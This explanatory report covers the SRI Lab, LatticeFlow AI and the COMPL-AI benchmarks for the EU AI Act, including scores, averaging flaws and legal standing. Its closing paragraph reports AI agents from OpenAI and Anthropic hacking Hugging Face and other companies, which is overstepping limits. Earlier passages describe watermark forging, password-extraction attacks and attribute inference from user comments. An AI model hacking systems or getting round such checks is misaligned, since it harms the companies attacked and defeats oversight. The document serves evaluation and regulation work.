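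In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues had a model write two sentences about the same thing in the same context and checked whether they conflicted. If they do, at least one must be false, so the check can reveal an error without consulting outside sources. ChatGPT contradicted itself in 17.7% of its sentences. The method cannot catch a falsehood that the model repeats consistently, and the automatic detector is itself a prompted language model that makes mistakes.

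In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and had the models infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. A model can do this even when the personal data is not in its training set, so protecting the training data would not prevent it.

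Jovanović, Staab and Vechev attacked watermarks in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. These watermarks slightly change a model's choice of words according to a secret rule, so that a detector can later recognise the text. By querying the model and studying its output, they could approximate the rule for under $50. They could then forge the watermark on other text or remove it from the model's own text. Their average success rate was above 80% against schemes that people had considered safe.

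Jovanović, who worked on this paper, also led the study of why loose bounds train best, so the move to language models did not require a new set of people. He, Staab and Vero later co-wrote *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024). Guldimann and Spiridonov are former interns of the SRI Lab, and another co-author, Mislav Balunović, had worked on certified training and on proofs of robustness to rotation.

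### LatticeFlow

Tsankov came to COMPL-AI through LatticeFlow, a company he founded in 2020 with two ETH professors, Vechev and Andreas Krause, and with Pavol Bielik, who had also been a researcher in the lab. Tsankov is chief executive and Bielik is chief technology officer. The company raised $2.8 million in January 2021 from investors led by btov and Global Founders Capital, according to Ilieva's *AI Startup Co-founded by Bulgarian Scientists Raises USD 2.8 Million*.

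The plan included assessing models from the start. In Science|Business' *ETH Zurich spin-off receives $2.8M for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Bielik said that the first step in making models more reliable was being able to assess them comprehensively. The announcement cited ERAN as an example of the founders' research.

Unlike ERAN, the early product searched image collections for wrong labels and poor samples. It also looked for "blind spots", kinds of image on which a model fails. LatticeFlow gave the example of models that inspect cars for damage. People who photograph a scratch often point at it, so the models learned that a finger means damage. The company fixed this by removing the fingers from the training images. A network could be locally robust around every photograph and still make this mistake, because no perturbation radius describes "the same car without the finger".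 The company received a $12 million investment in 2022 and expanded in Sofia next to INSAIT, according to INSAIT's *LatticeFlow*. Vechev also founded INSAIT.

The company, now called LatticeFlow AI, has since moved from vision models to assessing AI for companies that must manage legal and other risks. Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, gave it about $3 million for a platform called AI Assessments, according to a company announcement reproduced on ZoomInfo. In May 2025 it began paid work on language models with AI Insights, a risk evaluation service for businesses (LatticeFlow AI, 2025). In the announcement, it criticised existing leaderboards as lacking transparency, relevance and independence. In July 2026 it introduced a platform for controlling the risks of AI agents, promising "continuous technical evidence" for governance frameworks (LatticeFlow AI, 2026).

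On 16 September 2026 LatticeFlow AI announced a benchmark of political bias. The company reported its finding in the title of *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026), and it calls its framework the first independent one for measuring such bias. Eight days later it introduced a managed service for controlling AI risk.

LatticeFlow AI sells assessments in the market that COMPL-AI serves, and it tells potential customers that it helped develop COMPL-AI. Four of COMPL-AI's twelve authors are founders or current staff of the company: Tsankov, Bielik, Martin Vechev and Velko Vechev, whom LatticeFlow AI lists as a director of research and user experience. (Gregory Bonaert, who led the work on DeepT, is an engineer there.) The company is independent of the model developers, but it would benefit if regulators and customers accepted the framework's reading of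 the law. This does not make the reading wrong, and the code is public, so others can check how the framework produces a score.

### Stated and unstated reasons

In Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?*, which carries ETH's account of the project, Vechev said the researchers made COMPL-AI because the AI Act lacked a precise technical interpretation. Without one, developers could not easily build compliant models, and nobody could easily assess compliance. Staab made the same point about terms such as "safety" and "explainability". Guldimann and colleagues also hoped to help with the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models that the EU was then drafting, and the team shared its results with the EU's AI Office.

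Tsankov added a commercial reason when he spoke to Euronews (2024). He said that without such a tool, companies "would just not deploy in Europe because they don't know", and he called the law "scary legislation that can bite you". He has an interest in saying so, as chief executive of a company that sells assessments, but Meta and Apple were holding back some AI products in Europe at the time.

These statements explain a project about the AI Act, but not why a lab known for verifiers had started working on language models, and any answer to that is an inference. The success of ChatGPT probably mattered more than the limits of verification, as it did for much of computer science. Those limits explain well why the lab tested language models when it could not prove things about them. They explain less well why it chose to work on language models, since it could have gone on certifying small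 networks.

Departures from the lab may also have played a part. According to the SRI Lab's list of former members, Gagandeep Singh, who led the work on DeepZ and DeepPoly, went to the University of Illinois. Matthew Mirman, who led DiffAI, founded a company. Mark Niklas Müller, who worked on PRIMA and MN-BaB, stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher but also became chief technology officer of LogicStar, which makes AI agents for coding.

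### Did the lab give up on guarantees?

The SRI Lab still works on guarantees, although they are now a smaller part of its research. CTBench appeared in 2025, after COMPL-AI, and in June 2026 the lab still listed fairness and robustness certification among its topics, along with AI regulations.

Three of the four papers that the lab then showed as its newest are about measurement. One generates tests for the security of AI-written code, another generates questions that bring out bias in language models, and the third measures whether models go along with false theorems when asked to prove them. The fourth paper is about learning compact networks of Boolean operations. Maximilian Baader, who led the work on the lab's approximation theorem for interval analysis, is an author of both the security paper and the bias paper.

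## How does COMPL-AI turn the EU AI Act into measurements, and what did it find?

COMPL-AI consists of an interpretation of the AI Act and a set of benchmarks. The interpretation lists properties that a language model should have under the law, and the benchmarks measure as many of these properties as possible.

### The Act's categories and principles

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who gets a loan.

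Separate rules cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many tasks and include most large language models. Providers of these models must generally document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act classes the most capable GPAI models as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and protect them against cyberattacks.

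One model can fall under several of these categories. For example, a GPAI model inside a hiring tool is also part of a high-risk system. Guldimann and colleagues therefore collected the duties from every category and tagged each with its category. They left users to work out which duties apply to them.

They grouped the duties under six principles from Recital 27 of the Act:

- human agency and oversight
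- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being

Recitals explain a law's aims but create no duties of their own, so the legal force of a COMPL-AI requirement depends on the articles and annexes behind it. Most requirements have such a basis, but the one on harmful content rests only on recitals, and Guldimann and colleagues justify part of it by appealing to the "spirit" of the text.

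### From Article 15 to a score

Article 15, which comes under technical robustness and safety, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to have measures against attacks, including "adversarial examples". The lab had worked on adversarial examples since AI2, but Article 15 sets no perturbation radius or pass mark. Article 55 requires adversarial testing and cybersecurity for GPAI models with systemic risk.

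From these articles Guldimann and colleagues derived two technical requirements that they could test. One is cyberattack resilience, which has two benchmarks:

- TensorTrust uses attacks that people wrote while playing an online game. The model holds a secret password and must say "access granted" only to someone who enters it. An attack succeeds if the model grants access without the password or reveals it. The score is the share of attacks that fail.
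- LLM RuLES has 14 scenarios with fixed rules, such as keeping a secret or refereeing rock-paper-scissors. The score is the share of test cases in which the model breaks no rule.

Mistral-7B scored 0.31 on TensorTrust and 0.23 on LLM RuLES, so its cyberattack resilience score is the average of the two, 0.27. Even a perfect score would not guarantee that the model resists other attacks.

The other requirement, robustness and predictability, has five benchmarks, and their scores do not mean the same thing. One of them takes 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and alters them in ten ways that should not change the answer, such as adding typos. The score is

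min(1, accuracy on altered questions / accuracy on original questions).

Llama 2-7B scored 0.96, although it answered only 47% of MMLU questions correctly. The score is a ratio that is high when a model is equally accurate with and without typos, even if that accuracy is low.

Two other benchmarks change a text or question slightly so that the correct answer flips. The model receives the original with its answer and must then answer the changed version. Mistral-7B, which scored 0.98 on the altered MMLU questions, scored 0.12 on film reviews changed in this way. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the model probably often repeated the original answer.

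A fourth benchmark asks for forecasts of a quantity that can only rise, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, at five future dates. It converts the rank correlation ρ between forecasts and dates into a score of (1 + ρ)/2. Forecasts in random order would average 0.5, so Llama 2-13B's 0.57 is barely better than chance. On TensorTrust, a score of 0.57 means that the model resisted more than half of the attacks. (The fifth benchmark is based on the lab's study of self-contradiction.)

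### Requirements without a usable test

COMPL-AI lists eighteen technical requirements and has benchmarks for twelve of them. It has no requirement for human agency and oversight, because Guldimann and colleagues read this as a principle about society and whole systems that places no technical demands on the model alone.

Corrigibility is on COMPL-AI's list but has no test, because Guldimann and colleagues found no clear definition or benchmark for it. The term comes from Article 7, which sets out when a use of AI may be added to the high-risk list. One factor is whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". Guldimann and colleagues treated this as a property that models should have, but Article 7 is about whether people can undo an outcome, such as a wrongly refused loan, which depends mostly on the procedures around the model.

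COMPL-AI has no test for explainability either. Article 13 calls for information that helps to explain a high-risk system's output, but no adequate tool exists for language models, and models' explanations of their own answers are often unreliable.

COMPL-AI assesses interpretability, a related requirement, by measuring calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.98. Calibration helps users decide when to trust an answer, but a model can be well calibrated without anyone knowing how it reaches its answers. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only part of the requirement.

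Two of the other requirements without benchmarks are forms for the provider to fill in, one on energy use and one on the model's general description. Two more summarise results from elsewhere in the suite.

### The 2024 results

Guldimann and colleagues tested twelve models, nine with open weights and three closed, on up to 23 benchmarks. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. All twelve models are now far behind the best ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows seven of the models.

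| Model | Overall | Robustness | Cyberattack resilience | Capabilities | Disclosure of AI | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Yi-34B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
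| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Capable models still did poorly in some areas. Qwen1.5-72B had the second-highest capability score among the open models but the lowest fairness score of all twelve. In the disclosure test, each model had to deny being human in response to 74 yes-or-no questions, some of them misleading. Yi-34B did so only 36% of the time. Every model scored at least 0.96 on harmful content, which Guldimann and colleagues attribute to the alignment training that chatbots already receive.

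At COMPL-AI's launch, INSAIT (2024) highlighted that many models scored only around 50% on cybersecurity and fairness. The fairness figure is hard to interpret because it averages two benchmarks with very different scores. One checks whether a person's sex affects the model's judgement of their income, and the other checks whether the model makes the same recommendations to people from different groups. Mistral-7B scored 1.00 on the first and 0.02 on the second, for an average of 0.51. No model scored below 0.68 on income or above 0.41 on recommendations.

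All twelve models got the same score on two requirements. One was user privacy, where each scored a perfect 1 because the test could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. The test gave the model a person's name and checked whether the model completed that person's email address. The names came from a public dataset, and Guldimann and colleagues did not know what most of the models had trained on, so the perfect scores are very weak evidence that the models protect privacy.

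All twelve models scored 0 on traceability because none offered a watermark that the team could test. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, but this duty did not yet apply in 2024. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the marking duty began to apply to certain older systems on 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The marking must also be robust and reliable, and the lab's own attacks on watermarks suggest that this will be difficult.

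### What the averages hide

COMPL-AI averages benchmarks into requirements, requirements into principles, and principles into an overall score. GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score combines capabilities, interpretability, disclosure of AI and traceability:

(0.89 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0) / 4 = 0.71.

A perfect watermark would raise this to 0.96 and the overall score from 0.84 to 0.89, so a model that completely fails a legal duty loses 0.05 overall.

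Missing results also affect the averages. Claude 3 Opus has no interpretability score, so its transparency score is an average of three numbers instead of four, and the zero for traceability counts for more: (0.91 + 1.00 + 0) / 3 = 0.64. On the same three requirements, GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score would be 0.62, and its overall score would fall to 0.82, level with Claude's. Its lead in the table therefore depends on the interpretability score, which Claude lacks.

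Guldimann and colleagues weight everything equally because the Act does not rank its requirements. That is a fair reading of the Act, but it does not justify averaging, because a provider must meet every duty that applies to it, and doing well on one does not excuse failing another. The scores also depend on what is weighted equally. If one averages the requirements directly, without grouping them by principle, overall scores run from 0.67 to 0.81, and Yi-34B drops from just above Mixtral-8x7B to just below it.

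The researchers say the scores are not legal findings. COMPL-AI is "not an official auditing software", and they cannot translate a score into a verdict on compliance until official standards exist. They still conclude that none of the twelve models fully complied with the Act, mainly because the providers had not disclosed enough about their training and data.

### Bench-2-CoP and the rebuilt version

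A broader criticism is that common benchmarks miss the risks that regulators worry about most. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tested this claim using the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that matter for systemic risk. They took 194,955 questions from six common benchmarks and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label what each question tested. They chose this model after comparing three models' labels with those of human experts on 597 questions.

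None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research on its own. Five dealt with autonomy, 17 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 with offensive hacking. Prandi and colleagues classed more than 100,000 as tests of hallucination, largely because they counted wrong answers to ordinary knowledge questions as hallucinations.

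The choice of benchmarks explains some of this. All six consist of written questions with set answers, which can hardly show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and acknowledge that AI companies also commission specialised tests, which are often confidential. Their evidence still supports the narrower conclusion that common public benchmarks are not enough to show compliance.

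Bench-2-CoP did not audit COMPL-AI, although COMPL-AI's 2024 version also used MMLU, TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias. COMPL-AI included tests of resistance to attack that the six benchmarks lacked, so the percentages in Bench-2-CoP do not apply to it. It shares the main gap, however, because none of its benchmarks covered those three capabilities either. Guldimann and colleagues had decided that human oversight required nothing of the model itself, whereas the Code treats the ability to evade oversight as a property of the model.

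ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt the suite on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. In March 2026 the project's code repository, *COMPL-AI*, listed 27 tests, nine of which measure capabilities, compared with five in 2024. The nine include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real software bugs. Another new test, MASK, checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

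The new list has no tests for privacy, copyright, training data or traceability. Dropping the privacy test loses little, since its scores did not distinguish between models. But traceability was the only requirement that every model failed, and the underlying duty to mark AI-generated content is now in force. Old and new scores are not comparable even on the same benchmark, partly because the new version grades a model's written answer, while the old one often compared the probabilities of the answer options.

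The team also planned to cover the Code's Safety and Security chapter, but as of March 2026 it had not yet done so. None of the listed tests targets evading oversight or self-replication, and SWE-bench Verified is only indirectly relevant to automated AI research.

### The DeepSeek assessment

In 2025 INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, which sells such assessments, used COMPL-AI to test two small models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had made them by distillation, training the 8B version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 14B version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on the outputs of its larger R1 model.

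INSAIT reported that the two models ranked last on cybersecurity among all the models tested with COMPL-AI and below average on bias, but did well on toxicity. Comparing them with the original Llama and Qwen models is more informative than the ranking, because each pair has the same size and design. Distillation made the models easier to hijack and more biased, but less toxic.

INSAIT described the results as "serious compliance gaps" under the AI Act, but the framework cannot establish that, given what its developers wrote about scores and verdicts. The results also do not cover the full-sized R1.

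### Legal standing

The European Commission welcomed COMPL-AI when it launched. INSAIT quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as calling it "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements". The welcome gave COMPL-AI no official status, and the EU has since developed its own ways for providers to show compliance.

For GPAI models the main one is the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary guidance on transparency, copyright and safety. Providers may also show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so a company could submit COMPL-AI results as part of its evidence. For models with systemic risk, though, the Code requires much more than test scores. Providers must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life,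 monitor it after release and report serious incidents.

Only harmonised standards give providers a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume a provider complies unless there is evidence otherwise. Even the Code does not do this, and the standards are badly late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any for GPAI models. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the secrecy of the process, judging by the headline of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

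Partly because of these delays, the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and exams, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 15, the basis for much of COMPL-AI's robustness testing, therefore does not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. Article 55's duty to test GPAI models with systemic risk has applied since August 2025.

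Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the GPAI rules by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls. Its first investigations may concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies in early December 2026. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. None of the tests on COMPL-AI's March 2026 list measures whether an agent will break out of its test environment.
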